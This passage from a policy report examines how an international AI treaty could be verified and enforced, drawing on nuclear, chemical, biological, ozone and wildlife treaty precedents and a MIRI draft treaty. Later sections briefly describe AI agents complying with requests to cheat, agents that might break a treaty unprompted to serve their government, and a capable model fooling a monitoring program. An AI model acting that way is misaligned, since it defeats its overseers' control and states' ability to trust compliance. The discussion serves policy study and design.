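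A supplier that wants a sale can also weaken the standard. Geo News' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (2026) reports that the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a civil nuclear agreement in July 2026 that does not require the protocol. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, a Reuters story of 18 November, reports that inspectors would give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they were already on the site. These notice periods match the protocol's, but they would apply only at declared sites, so the terms omit the access to undeclared sites that the protocol was written to add. The IAEA's director general called the outcome "very satisfactory". Congress has yet to approve the deal.

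An AI treaty could make inspection a condition of buying chips, as Australia does for uranium. This should work better than it did for nuclear technology because there are few chip suppliers, as long as none of them makes an exception for a valued customer. But the Additional Protocol, which gives nuclear inspectors access to undeclared sites, has taken almost thirty years to reach its present coverage, and AI developers release new generations of models within months. An AI treaty would therefore have to include such access from the beginning.

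### A right that nobody has used

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its parties the strongest inspection right in any worldwide treaty. Any party can request a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory, and the accused state may not refuse. The OPCW, which runs the convention, gives that state at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country. The state must then let them into the site within 108 hours. The state can protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment, putting papers away and logging off computers.

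The Chemical Weapons Convention makes a request for an inspection hard to block. The OPCW's executive council has 12 hours to stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive. Stopping one requires the votes of three quarters of its members, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.

But no state has ever used this right (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*), though there have been occasions to do so. In 2024, the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but no official OPCW investigation followed (Wasil 2024, *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*).

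A request for an inspection amounts to a public accusation. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish or malicious, and the accused may demand an inspection in return. The accuser may also have to reveal how it learned of the site. Some governments have also weakened the right to inspect through domestic law. The American law that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention contains no such exception.

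The unused right might still deter cheating, but nobody can measure that, and other states may no longer believe that anyone would use it. Inspections that require no accusation have a much better record. Under New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, each side could make up to 18 short-notice visits a year without giving a reason. They carried out more than 300 before the pandemic interrupted the visits in 2020.

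### A treaty with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but provides no inspectors. A party that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union, which had helped draft the convention, could veto any action there. It went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research.

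In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave it no way to send inspectors. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Russia's president admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

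Governments spent six years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would endanger biodefence and drug industry secrets without reliably catching cheats. Both objections can be true, since visits to declared laboratories would have burdened honest companies most.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares the convention's difficulties with those of military AI, and predicts that AI will be harder to verify because software is intangible and has both civilian and military uses. The comparison suits research on better training methods, which needs little equipment and looks much like permitted work. It suits large training runs less well, because they need thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count.

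### What older inspection clauses suggest

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari compared inspection provisions in past treaties in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Uppsala University, June 2026). They used the university's database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015, and distinguished treaties whose parties inspect one another from those that rely on an institution, either a new one or an existing one such as the IAEA.

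In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases and used institutional inspectors in 5%. Treaties with more members used institutional inspectors in 47% of cases. Andersson Sundén and colleagues take this as a strong precedent for an AI inspectorate, because hundreds of states could hardly organise visits to one another, and a government finds it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. The precedent is weaker than they suggest, since even treaties with more members used institutional inspectors less than half the time.

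They also found that institutional inspectors use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as parties that inspect each other. The IAEA, for example, has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. They therefore conclude that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring of computing, with visits to follow up anything suspicious.

The ratio is weak evidence for that conclusion. The study came out of a two-day research event, and it reports the ratio without the counts behind it, which may be small in a set of 99. The institutions also inspect different things. The IAEA mostly watches civilian plants, while two-country treaties mostly concern missiles and warheads, where neither side would want foreign cameras. The difference may reflect how secret the sites are rather than who inspects them. In terms of secrecy, a commercial data centre may be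 closer to a civilian reactor, but one that trains a country's most advanced model may be closer to a missile factory.

Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. They could weigh large vehicles leaving the plant and x-ray some of them, but could not enter the plant. This worked because a missile has to leave through a gate. Measuring a data centre's power use and network traffic from outside gives some clues about its activity, but Scher and colleagues expect that these measurements would not be enough to rule out forbidden training.

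Andersson Sundén and colleagues name further differences between AI control and older arms control. Sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether a model's abilities are dangerous. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI rules would also need constant revision, whereas the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work.

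### Inspection in the MIRI draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines several of these methods. Each party would give the treaty body a register of its large chip clusters, with locations, quantities and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Each party would also announce any transfer of AI chips two weeks ahead. Article VII provides for continuous checks at the registered data centres, using resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it matched the records. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

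Military and intelligence data centres could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. That would make the treaty easier for their governments to accept, although Scher and colleagues admit that other parties may find it unfair.

Article IX covers researchers because a small group with few chips can develop better AI methods. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in selected organisations. The researchers' own governments could oversee the interviews. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of.

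Article X would let any party request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. Once the executive council agreed, the host country would have 24 hours to open the site. The accuser and the accused would both have to approve the inspectors, who would come from lists prepared in advance. No country would face more than 20 such inspections a year.

| | Notice | Who can stop an inspection | Use so far |
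|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol | Usually 24 hours | Nobody, under the rules | Routine |
| New START | Short, within a yearly quota | Nobody, under the rules | Over 300 inspections |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (challenge) | 12 hours, then up to 108 more for access | Three quarters of the council | None |
| MIRI draft (challenge) | 24 hours | Any council member | Not in force |

Because the draft treaty's council acts by consensus, the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory. No country has that power under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and these are the two countries whose cheating would matter most. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each of them run its own verification effort and by forbidding parties to interfere with one another's satellites and other intelligence tools. But settling a suspicion raised by intelligence often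 requires an on-site inspection.

A quota like New START's would solve much of this problem. If the United States and China could each inspect a fixed number of sites in the other's territory without the council's consent, neither would need to make an accusation, and the limit would prevent harassment. Giving the inspected state a say over who inspects it is easier to defend. The IAEA also lets governments reject individual inspectors, and a host should be more willing to open a sensitive site to inspectors it has approved in advance. But Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors in 2023, so the treaty body would need a list of inspectors long enough to continue its work after such refusals.

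Other countries would object for a different reason: the treaty body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China. A French or Indian company would have to show its training code to an organisation that reported to the governments of its two main competitors. Promises of confidentiality would not remove that worry. The treaty body could instead send the raw data only to a neutral technical staff, and tell the two governments only what bears on compliance. That would make membership easier to accept, though Washington and Beijing might then trust the findings less.

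The draft also protects anyone who reports a violation in good faith. Parties could not dismiss, prosecute or threaten whistleblowers or their families. Contracts that forbade such reports would be void, and other parties would offer asylum. Pasechnik's defection shows how much one insider can reveal about a programme that outsiders cannot visit. Scher and colleagues note that nuclear safeguards do not explicitly protect whistleblowers. They leave out rewards for whistleblowers because these might look like paying citizens to betray their country.

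In his later paper, Scher suggests a model from financial regulation. The American financial regulator pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards would probably work best against companies. A state would select and watch the staff of a secret project, and the promise of asylum helps only people who can leave.

### Which checks are ready

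Inspectors could start visiting data centres now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates such visits as deployable but labour-intensive, and notes that occasional visits cannot replace continuous monitoring. The highest level of auditing, designed to detect active deception, is not yet feasible. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes on-site inspection as established but invasive. Video inspection gives less confidence but is intrusive mainly during setup. Governments could try both methods before they need them for a treaty, by using them to check where exported chips have gone.

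In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals and divide the task into monitoring known sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden sites. They judge the first two to be technically manageable, partly because few companies make the chips and inspectors can always have a known site switched off. Finding hidden sites is the weak point, and it gets harder as dangerous training needs less compute. They consider only technical feasibility, not objections about law, commerce or sovereignty, so a method they call sufficient may still be one that no government would accept.

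Scher's paper covers restrictions on research and lists 28 possible checks. The table combines its findings with those of the other studies.

| Check | How ready it is | What the inspected side gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Channels for whistleblowers | Ready | Little |
| Interviews with researchers | Ready | Some privacy, perhaps some secrets |
| Visits to declared data centres | Ready, but labour-intensive | Physical access for foreigners |
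| AI review of a developer's code | Adaptable from existing tools | Little, if only the verdict leaves the building |
| Proof of what chips are computing | Needs substantial research | Little, if it works |
| Finding undeclared sites | Least reliable | Tolerance of foreign intelligence gathering |

The inspection methods that would best protect secrets are mostly the least developed. Aarne and Petrie hope that their proposed chip devices could eventually prove compliance without exposing secrets. Until such devices exist, a treaty would depend on on-site inspectors, the arrangement governments like least. Funding verification methods that protect secrets now could therefore help participation as much as compliance.

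### When AI systems do the research

Interviews, auditors and whistleblowers all work because frontier research has needed rare human experts, who can reveal what they know. As AI systems take over more of that research, a project needs fewer experts. Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of the work, and perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. If AI does all of it, a project will need only compute, and undeclared data centres will be even more dangerous.

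The change also helps inspectors, because reading everything a human researcher writes would be a serious intrusion, while monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections. Automated classifiers could read users' prompts and the model's outputs, and flag forbidden research for human review. AI companies already screen for other misuse this way and could add AI research fairly easily.

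Proving to a foreign government that the screening covers every chip would be much harder. The screened content would also include customers' medical questions, business plans and perhaps military work, so few governments would let foreign officials read it. They might let a program read it if all parties had examined the program and it could report only suspected violations. Each side would still have to trust that the other had not tampered with the program and that a more capable model could not fool it.

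A treaty might instead let chips run only approved models that either cannot do advanced AI research or refuse to. Scher finds that developers have no robust way to establish that a model meets either condition. The restriction would also take useful assistants away from programmers and scientists, making it a much more burdensome commitment than the 2025 draft envisaged.

### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

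Officials who receive an illegal order sometimes refuse it or tell someone. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, may do neither. *Treaty-Following AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than people did. An agent built to serve its government without regard for law might even break a treaty without an order, if it judged that this would help the government, and other states could not tell whether anyone had ordered it to.

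The article proposes AI agents that generally obey their government but refuse any action that would violate a designated treaty. It builds on earlier work by O'Keefe and others on agents that follow domestic law. Suppose the United States and China agreed not to use AI for uncontrolled automated AI research, and both deployed only such agents. If an official ordered this research, the agents would refuse. Inspectors would only need to confirm that the agents were the agreed version, without reading the government's instructions to them, which could protect most military and commercial secrets.

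However, confirming the version is itself a difficult inspection. It requires proof of which software a chip is running, and methods for checking this still need substantial research. Assurance about declared agents also does not extend to undeclared ones. Finally, developers cannot yet guarantee that a model will follow any set of rules, particularly when someone is trying to trick it.

Treaty texts are also ambiguous, and an agent would have to decide by itself what a disputed clause meant, perhaps thousands of times a day. The article suggests that agents could apply the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation, or that a treaty could set its own rules and create a body to decide disputes. Both governments would have to accept the same reading before either let that reading bind its armed forces.

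For now the proposal covers only agents that states deploy and leaves private companies' agents for later work. But companies do most of the research that an AI ban would restrict, so governments would have to impose the same design on their own developers, and other states would want inspections to confirm that they had.

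## What should happen when a member breaks the rules?

If a satellite image or a whistleblower suggests that a party to an AI treaty is breaking it, someone has to present the evidence to the accused government, judge its answer and decide what the other parties should do. Existing treaties differ in how long this takes, who decides, and whether the first response is help or punishment. A slow response does limited harm when the violation involves a few thousand tonnes of a banned gas, but it could make a ban on superintelligence fail.

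### Help first: the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol has one of the longest-running procedures for handling breaches. Its parties adopted a provisional version in 1990 and a final one in 1992, and revised it in 1998. A case can start in three ways:

- One government can accuse another. UNEP's *Annex II* (1998) requires a written complaint with corroborating information, which the protocol's secretariat must send to the accused within two weeks.
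- The secretariat can raise a case itself, usually because a country's yearly figures show too much production or consumption.
- A government can report itself if it has tried in good faith and still cannot comply.

Governments have hardly ever accused one another. Nearly all cases come from the yearly figures or from the country concerned.

The case then goes to the Implementation Committee, made up of ten parties that the others elect for two years. The committee normally meets twice a year. It hears the country's explanation and tries to agree on a plan, with yearly limits, for returning to compliance. It then makes a recommendation to the yearly Meeting of the Parties, which decides. A party involved in a case may not help write or adopt the recommendation on it, even if it sits on the committee.

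UNEP's *Annex V* lists the possible responses in rising order of severity. The parties can offer help, such as money, training or technology. They can also issue a caution, or suspend some of the country's rights under the protocol, including rights to trade in the gases and to receive funding. They have cautioned many countries but have never formally suspended one.

Most cases are small. For example, UNEP's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations*, which has more than a thousand entries, records that in 2025 Israel reported itself for exceeding its limit on HCFCs, the milder gases that first replaced CFCs. The limit was 1.6 tonnes, weighted by how much the gases damage ozone. Israel said it was preparing a plan of action, and the committee took note.

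### Russia's missed deadline

Russia was the first serious test of the procedure. Industrialised countries had to stop using CFCs by 1 January 1996. In May 1995 the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, told the other parties that Russia and several of its neighbours would miss the deadline, and asked for several more years. The Soviet Union had been one of the world's largest producers of CFCs, and the Russian economy had since collapsed.

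The protocol did not allow extensions, so the committee treated the request as a self-report. In December 1995 the parties supported international funding for Russia, on condition that it kept to a timetable and supplied proper figures. They also told Russia not to export the gases except to other former Soviet states, partly because smugglers were selling Russian CFCs in the West. Russia objected, but the parties adopted the decision.

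In 1996 Russia still used well over 10,000 tonnes of CFCs, although its limit was zero apart from a few exempted uses. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects, gave it roughly $60 million to convert its factories, and released the money only while the committee was satisfied with Russia's progress. Donor governments also paid Russian producers to close their plants, and CFC production there stopped at the end of 2000. By 2002 the parties could confirm that Russia was back in compliance, about six years late.

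The managerial school can claim this as evidence that help works, and the enforcement school can reply that the help came with a threat to withdraw it. Either way, the method depended on a government that wanted to comply but lacked the money. A state that hid a superintelligence project would want something the other parties could not offer, and it probably wouldn't be short of money.

### A secret breach that the atmosphere revealed

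The next serious test involved concealment. CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. A worldwide ban took full effect in 2010, and countries had reported almost no production since then. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka, an American government scientist, and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, since 2012. Illegal production was the most likely explanation.

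The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted foam companies in China, and 18 of them admitted using CFC-11. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace an increase in emissions of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China. This was between 40% and 60% of the global rise. Nobody has firmly established where the rest came from.

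China maintained that its inspectors had found only small illegal producers, but it raided factories, prosecuted offenders and expanded its monitoring. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and emissions from eastern China returned to their earlier level. No government filed a complaint against China, and the parties never formally found it in breach. The parties asked everyone for information and discussed the problem at their meetings, but most of the pressure on China came from the published measurements.

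This outcome is encouraging, since exposure was enough to change a major power's behaviour. But the violators were foam companies whose product was worth little to the Chinese state. The violation also lasted about six years and slightly delayed the recovery of the ozone layer. And other countries could detect it from abroad because the gas drifted across the border, which would not happen with a training run.

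### Trade suspensions under the wildlife convention

CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, punishes breaches much more readily. Its Standing Committee, made up mainly of governments representing their regions, meets between full conferences and can recommend that all parties stop trading with a country in one species or in every species the convention covers. The usual reasons are that the country has no adequate wildlife law, has not filed its trade reports for three years, or lets exporters sell more of a species than its population can sustain. The committee normally warns the country and offers help first.

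In *Enforcing CITES* (2013), the lawyer Peter Sand counted more than 40 countries that had faced such suspensions since 1985. Most got their trade back after passing the missing law, filing the reports or agreeing to a plan. Thailand, for example, lost its legal wildlife trade in 1991 and regained it in 1992 after passing a new law. Italy went through much the same in 1992 and 1993. Suspensions have mostly failed in countries with little working government, such as Somalia, which has been suspended for about two decades.

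These results show that countries often do what is needed to end a suspension, which may be less than the convention was meant to achieve. In March 2023 the CITES secretariat told members to stop commercial trade with Mexico in all listed species because Mexico had not stopped illegal fishing for totoaba, a fish whose swim bladder sells for high prices in China. The nets also drown the vaquita, a porpoise of which only about ten remained. The suspension ended after 17 days, when Mexico had submitted an acceptable plan but before anyone could tell whether it would work.

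The wildlife rules have two features that would suit an AI treaty. A committee can act between conferences, and the penalty is something members directly control. A similar committee could stop chip sales to a country that had failed to register its clusters or pass a licensing law. The threat would be weaker against a state that already had enough chips.

### Syria and the loss of a vote

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which foreign ships had removed by mid-2014. But Syria's air force kept using chemical weapons. A joint team from the United Nations and the OPCW blamed the government for several attacks, but Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in 2017. The convention's parties responded in June 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself name those responsible.

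The new investigators reported in April 2020 that Syrian aircraft had dropped sarin on the town of Ltamenah on 24 and 30 March 2017, and that a helicopter had dropped chlorine on its hospital on 25 March. The OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and the places where it had made them. Syria did not do so, and on 21 April 2021 the full conference of parties took away its right to vote, stand for the council and hold any office in the organisation. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions. Russia and China voted against but had no veto.

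The penalty came four years after the attacks and was slight for a government fighting for survival. Syria still did not declare its remaining weapons. In January 2023 the investigators also held its air force responsible for a 2018 chlorine attack that killed 43 people in Douma, and that November the parties called on states to stop supplying Syria with certain chemicals. These measures had no visible effect on the government either.

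Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new authorities invited the OPCW in. The organisation thought there might be more than 100 sites connected with chemical weapons, several times the number Assad had declared. *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (Naharnet, 2026) reports that inspectors have since found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. On 9 July 2026 the council restored Syria's rights. *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026), from the Syrian state news agency, reports that the council decided this by consensus. The council also approved plans to destroy some of the newly declared stockpile at a site north of Damascus.

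The suspension therefore ended because the government changed, not because the punishment worked. The investigation was more useful than the penalty. It recorded who had carried out the attacks, so that this finding did not come only from Syria's enemies, and it confirmed that Syria's declarations were incomplete. The offer to restore a suspended right also gave the new government a small reward for cooperating.

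| | First response | Strongest response used | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and CFCs | Conditional funding | Limits on exports | About six years from the deadline to compliance |
| CFC-11 from China | Publicity and requests for information | None | About one year from exposure to a large fall |
| Mexico and totoaba | Requests for a better plan | Suspension of wildlife trade | 17 days from suspension to an accepted plan |
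| Syria and chemical weapons | 90 days to make declarations | Loss of voting rights | Four years from attack to penalty |

### Thirty-six hours and five days

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is designed to be much quicker. Under Article XI, any party can raise a concern about another by notifying that party, the Director-General and the executive council. The accused party must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation, and Scher and colleagues think even five may be too long.

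If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can ask the council to step in. The council can share what it knows, have the technical body collect documents and hold closed meetings of experts, or order a challenge inspection. If it finds a violation, it can:

- require more monitoring or restrict the country's AI work
- require the country to give up AI hardware
- call for sanctions
- recommend "Protective Actions", which range from sabotage to military strikes.

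Unlike the ozone treaty's list, this one does not begin with help, and the council can use the measures in any order. The same article also applies to countries that mistreat whistleblowers or misuse Protective Actions, so a state that attacked a harmless data centre could itself face penalties. The short deadlines are meant to persuade governments to wait for a ruling before attacking.

### An undeclared data centre

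A hypothetical party, Tarsia, says it has registered all its large chip clusters. Another party's satellites photograph a new warehouse with heavy cooling equipment and a power supply large enough for about 20,000 H100s.

The other party notifies Tarsia on day 0. Tarsia acknowledges the notice a day and a half later, and on day 5 it explains that the warehouse holds a film studio's graphics computers. The other party does not believe this and on day 6 asks for a challenge inspection. The draft sets no deadline for the council's decision, but if officials in Washington and Beijing need three days, they approve the inspection on day 9. Tarsia then has 24 hours to open the site, so inspectors enter on day 10.

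They find 20,000 AI chips training a model. Under the earlier assumptions, the chips needed 14 hours to exceed the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. If training began on the day of the notice, Tarsia had broken the ban before it had to acknowledge receipt.

Whether day 10 is too late depends on what Tarsia was trying to build. A model at 10^24 FLOP would be far behind the leading ones. A run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times larger, would be less than a fifth finished by day 10. The table shows how long sites of different sizes would need.

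| H100s at the site | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6 days | 19 months |
| 20,000 | 14 hours | 58 days |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |

The procedure would therefore stop a very large run at a small or medium site if somebody noticed it early. It might not stop one at a site with 100,000 chips, although a building that used well over 100 megawatts would be hard to hide for long. The margins also shrink every year. If training methods became three times as efficient, the 58 days would fall to about 19 for a model of the same ability. The table's figures hold only if the other party sees the warehouse on the day training starts, but that could easily happen months later.

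The right response also depends on who built the site. If a private company had hidden it from the Tarsian government, Tarsia would presumably shut the site down, and the treaty body could help train inspectors and improve the country's chip records. If a Tarsian ministry had built it, extra monitoring would be too weak a response. The council could require Tarsia to surrender the chips, worth about $625 million at 2025 prices. That would punish the violation and make it harder to repeat.

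But surrendering the chips would not undo the training. During the 24 hours before the inspectors enter, the other parties may watch the site and search the people and vehicles leaving it, but somebody could send a copy of the model out by cable. The draft's list of responses doesn't include finding and deleting copies. A treaty drafted now should add this, even though nobody could be sure of finding them all.

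### Stopping the chips before settling the argument

Offering help before penalties works when a breach can continue for a while without doing permanent harm. That would be true of most breaches of an AI treaty, such as late registers, weak licensing laws and small clusters that an owner forgot to declare. Punishing these immediately would discourage governments from reporting their own mistakes the way Israel did.

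If a suspected training run might produce a dangerous system within weeks, the treaty could require the accused member to switch off the suspected chips before disputing the accusation. The draft already has a similar rule for registered sites, where the owner must shut down chips if inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing. Extending the rule to suspected undeclared sites would make the other deadlines less urgent, because a stopped run cannot get more dangerous while diplomats talk.

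False alarms would be affordable. If the Tarsian warehouse did belong to a film studio and its chips would otherwise rent for $2 an hour each, ten idle days would cost just under $10 million. The treaty body could repay that from a common fund, or charge it to an accuser who had acted in bad faith. Without such a rule, governments might use accusations to shut down a competitor's data centres. At the same rent, a site with 100,000 chips would lose $48 million in ten days, and perhaps some customers.

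The shutdown would also have to be visible from outside, for example through a cut in the power supply. A state determined to finish its training run would ignore the order or pretend to obey it. But refusing would itself be a violation, which the other parties could observe without knowing what the chips were doing. They could then respond within days instead of waiting for proof of forbidden training.

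The treaty would need to define in advance which suspicions trigger a shutdown. The most practical test is the size of a computing cluster, because outsiders can estimate it from its power use and cooling. Intent is a poor test because governments would argue about it for months.

Some lawyers would object to giving a treaty body such strong powers. *New generation of environmental noncompliance procedures and the question of legitimacy* argues that governments accept the newer environmental procedures as legitimate because they assume these procedures help states comply and cannot drastically suspend their rights. An AI treaty with such powers could not rely on that assumption, so it would have to earn acceptance in other ways, such as published evidence, a quick hearing and compensation for mistakes.

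### When the accused sits on the council

Tarsia has no vote on the executive council, but the United States and China do. Nothing in the draft stops a member from voting on its own case, so either country could block a finding that it had broken the treaty, or any penalty, as easily as it could block an inspection.

New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, had the same weakness. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the treaty left disputes to a commission of the two countries, which also decided by consensus. In January 2023 the United States formally accused Russia of refusing to resume inspections. The commission could do nothing, because it had not met since October 2021. Russia suspended its participation the next month, and the United States later cancelled the visas of Russian inspectors. The treaty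 expired in February 2026 with the dispute unresolved.

The ozone treaty avoids this problem by barring the accused member from helping to make the recommendation, but that would not work in a council of two. If China were accused and had to stand aside, the United States would be the only judge, and China would never agree to that. Recusal becomes reasonable only in a larger council. In a council of nine, for example, the other eight could decide by a majority of six, so that the accuser and its closest allies could not convict anyone on their own. The OPCW's members elect its council, and in November 2023 they did not re-elect Russia. The United States and China would probably insist on permanent seats, but they might accept a rule that suspended a member's veto in its own case.

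If both countries refuse even that, the treaty could separate finding a violation from punishing it. Independent investigators would establish the facts and publish them, as the OPCW's team did for Syria, and no council member could stop the report. The other parties could then draw their own conclusions. Under the draft, either council member can veto the technical body's decisions, so the draft would have to state that a report of facts is not a decision.

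Alternatively, a penalty could take effect unless the council voted to stop it. The World Trade Organization adopted this approach in 1995. Before then, a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling against it. Now a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, rejects it. An AI treaty could similarly stop chip sales automatically to any party that keeps inspectors out for more than 24 hours. That would leave the council much less to decide, but a government that dislikes automatic penalties can stay out of the treaty.

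Taking the case to the United Nations would probably be no quicker. Chatham House finds that most international institutions lack the means to constrain powerful states and companies in AI, and that the UN also lacks the necessary speed and technical capacity.

The veto would matter less if both countries wanted the ban to hold. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If both governments agreed, one that was wrongly suspected of cheating would have good reason to let inspectors confirm its compliance. But a government that had decided to race would no longer want the ban to hold, and it would still have its veto.

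## Can sanctions or force stop a state that refuses?

A government that has decided to build superintelligence will not stop because it loses a vote or receives a caution. Other states could then damage its economy with sanctions, or sabotage or bomb its data centres. No state is known to have done this to stop an AI project, but governments have for decades used sanctions and force against countries that wanted nuclear weapons. The main cases are Iran, which has no nuclear weapons as far as outsiders know, and North Korea, which has dozens.

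### Iran: sanctions that led to a bargain

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed a secret uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Enrichment can produce reactor fuel or, taken further, material for bombs. Iran belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors soon found that it had hidden nuclear work from them for eighteen years. Iran suspended enrichment in October 2003, during talks with Britain, France and Germany, but AP's *US–Iran nuclear timeline* records that it announced a restart in February 2006. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council that month, and the council imposed its first sanctions in December, more than four years after the plant was exposed.

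The UN sanctions on Iran mostly covered arms, nuclear technology and named people and companies, because Russia and China would not vote for much more. Harsher sanctions came in 2012, when the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States threatened to shut out foreign banks that helped pay for it. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013. But the number of Iranian centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, grew from 164 in 2006 to about 19,000 in 2013.

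Under a July 2015 agreement, Iran kept about 5,000 centrifuges enriching uranium, shipped out nearly all its enriched material and accepted the Additional Protocol. In return, other governments lifted most of their nuclear sanctions. The agreement lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. Sanctions helped produce this result, but so did the United States' decision to drop its demand that Iran stop enriching altogether. An AI treaty could offer a similar compromise, such as allowing supervised training just below the ceiling, but this would satisfy only a state willing to forgo superintelligence.

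President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying with the limits. A year later Iran began to exceed the limits, and in April 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60%, close to the 90% used in weapons. States give in to sanctions to get them lifted, and after 2018 Iran had reason to doubt that any concession would achieve that.

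The 2015 agreement also kept permanent members of the UN Security Council from using their veto to block the return of sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that decision. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in late September. Russia and China called the move invalid and refused to apply them. Automatic penalties in an AI treaty would have the same weakness, because their effect would depend on whether the target's main trading partners applied them.

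### Bombing a programme and losing sight of it

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning. The United States joined on 22 June with bombs designed to reach deeply buried plants. In twelve days the two countries destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing began. With further enrichment, that would be enough for about ten nuclear weapons.

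The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Iran struck targets in the Gulf states and closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil exports. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) describes a memorandum that both presidents signed on 17 June. Iran again promised never to build nuclear weapons and agreed to dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, while the United States promised to end all sanctions. They allowed 60 days to negotiate the rest, but fighting resumed within two weeks.

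Accounts differ on whether the Iran war is over. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) treats the June memorandum as the end of the war. On 17 November, Nakhoul and Irish's *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026) described nearly nine months of war and warned that fighting could resume before diplomacy offered a way out. CGTN's *Trump says US no longer seeking Iran agreement* (2026) reports that Trump gave up on a deal on 1 December, with an American naval blockade still in place.

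Outsiders now know less about Iran's nuclear material than they did before the bombing. According to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, a Reuters story of 19 November, the highly enriched uranium remains unaccounted for, and in the latest quarter inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that the IAEA does not know exactly where the new enrichment plant at Isfahan is or whether it holds nuclear material. The agency has also noticed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels where Iran probably stores enriched uranium.

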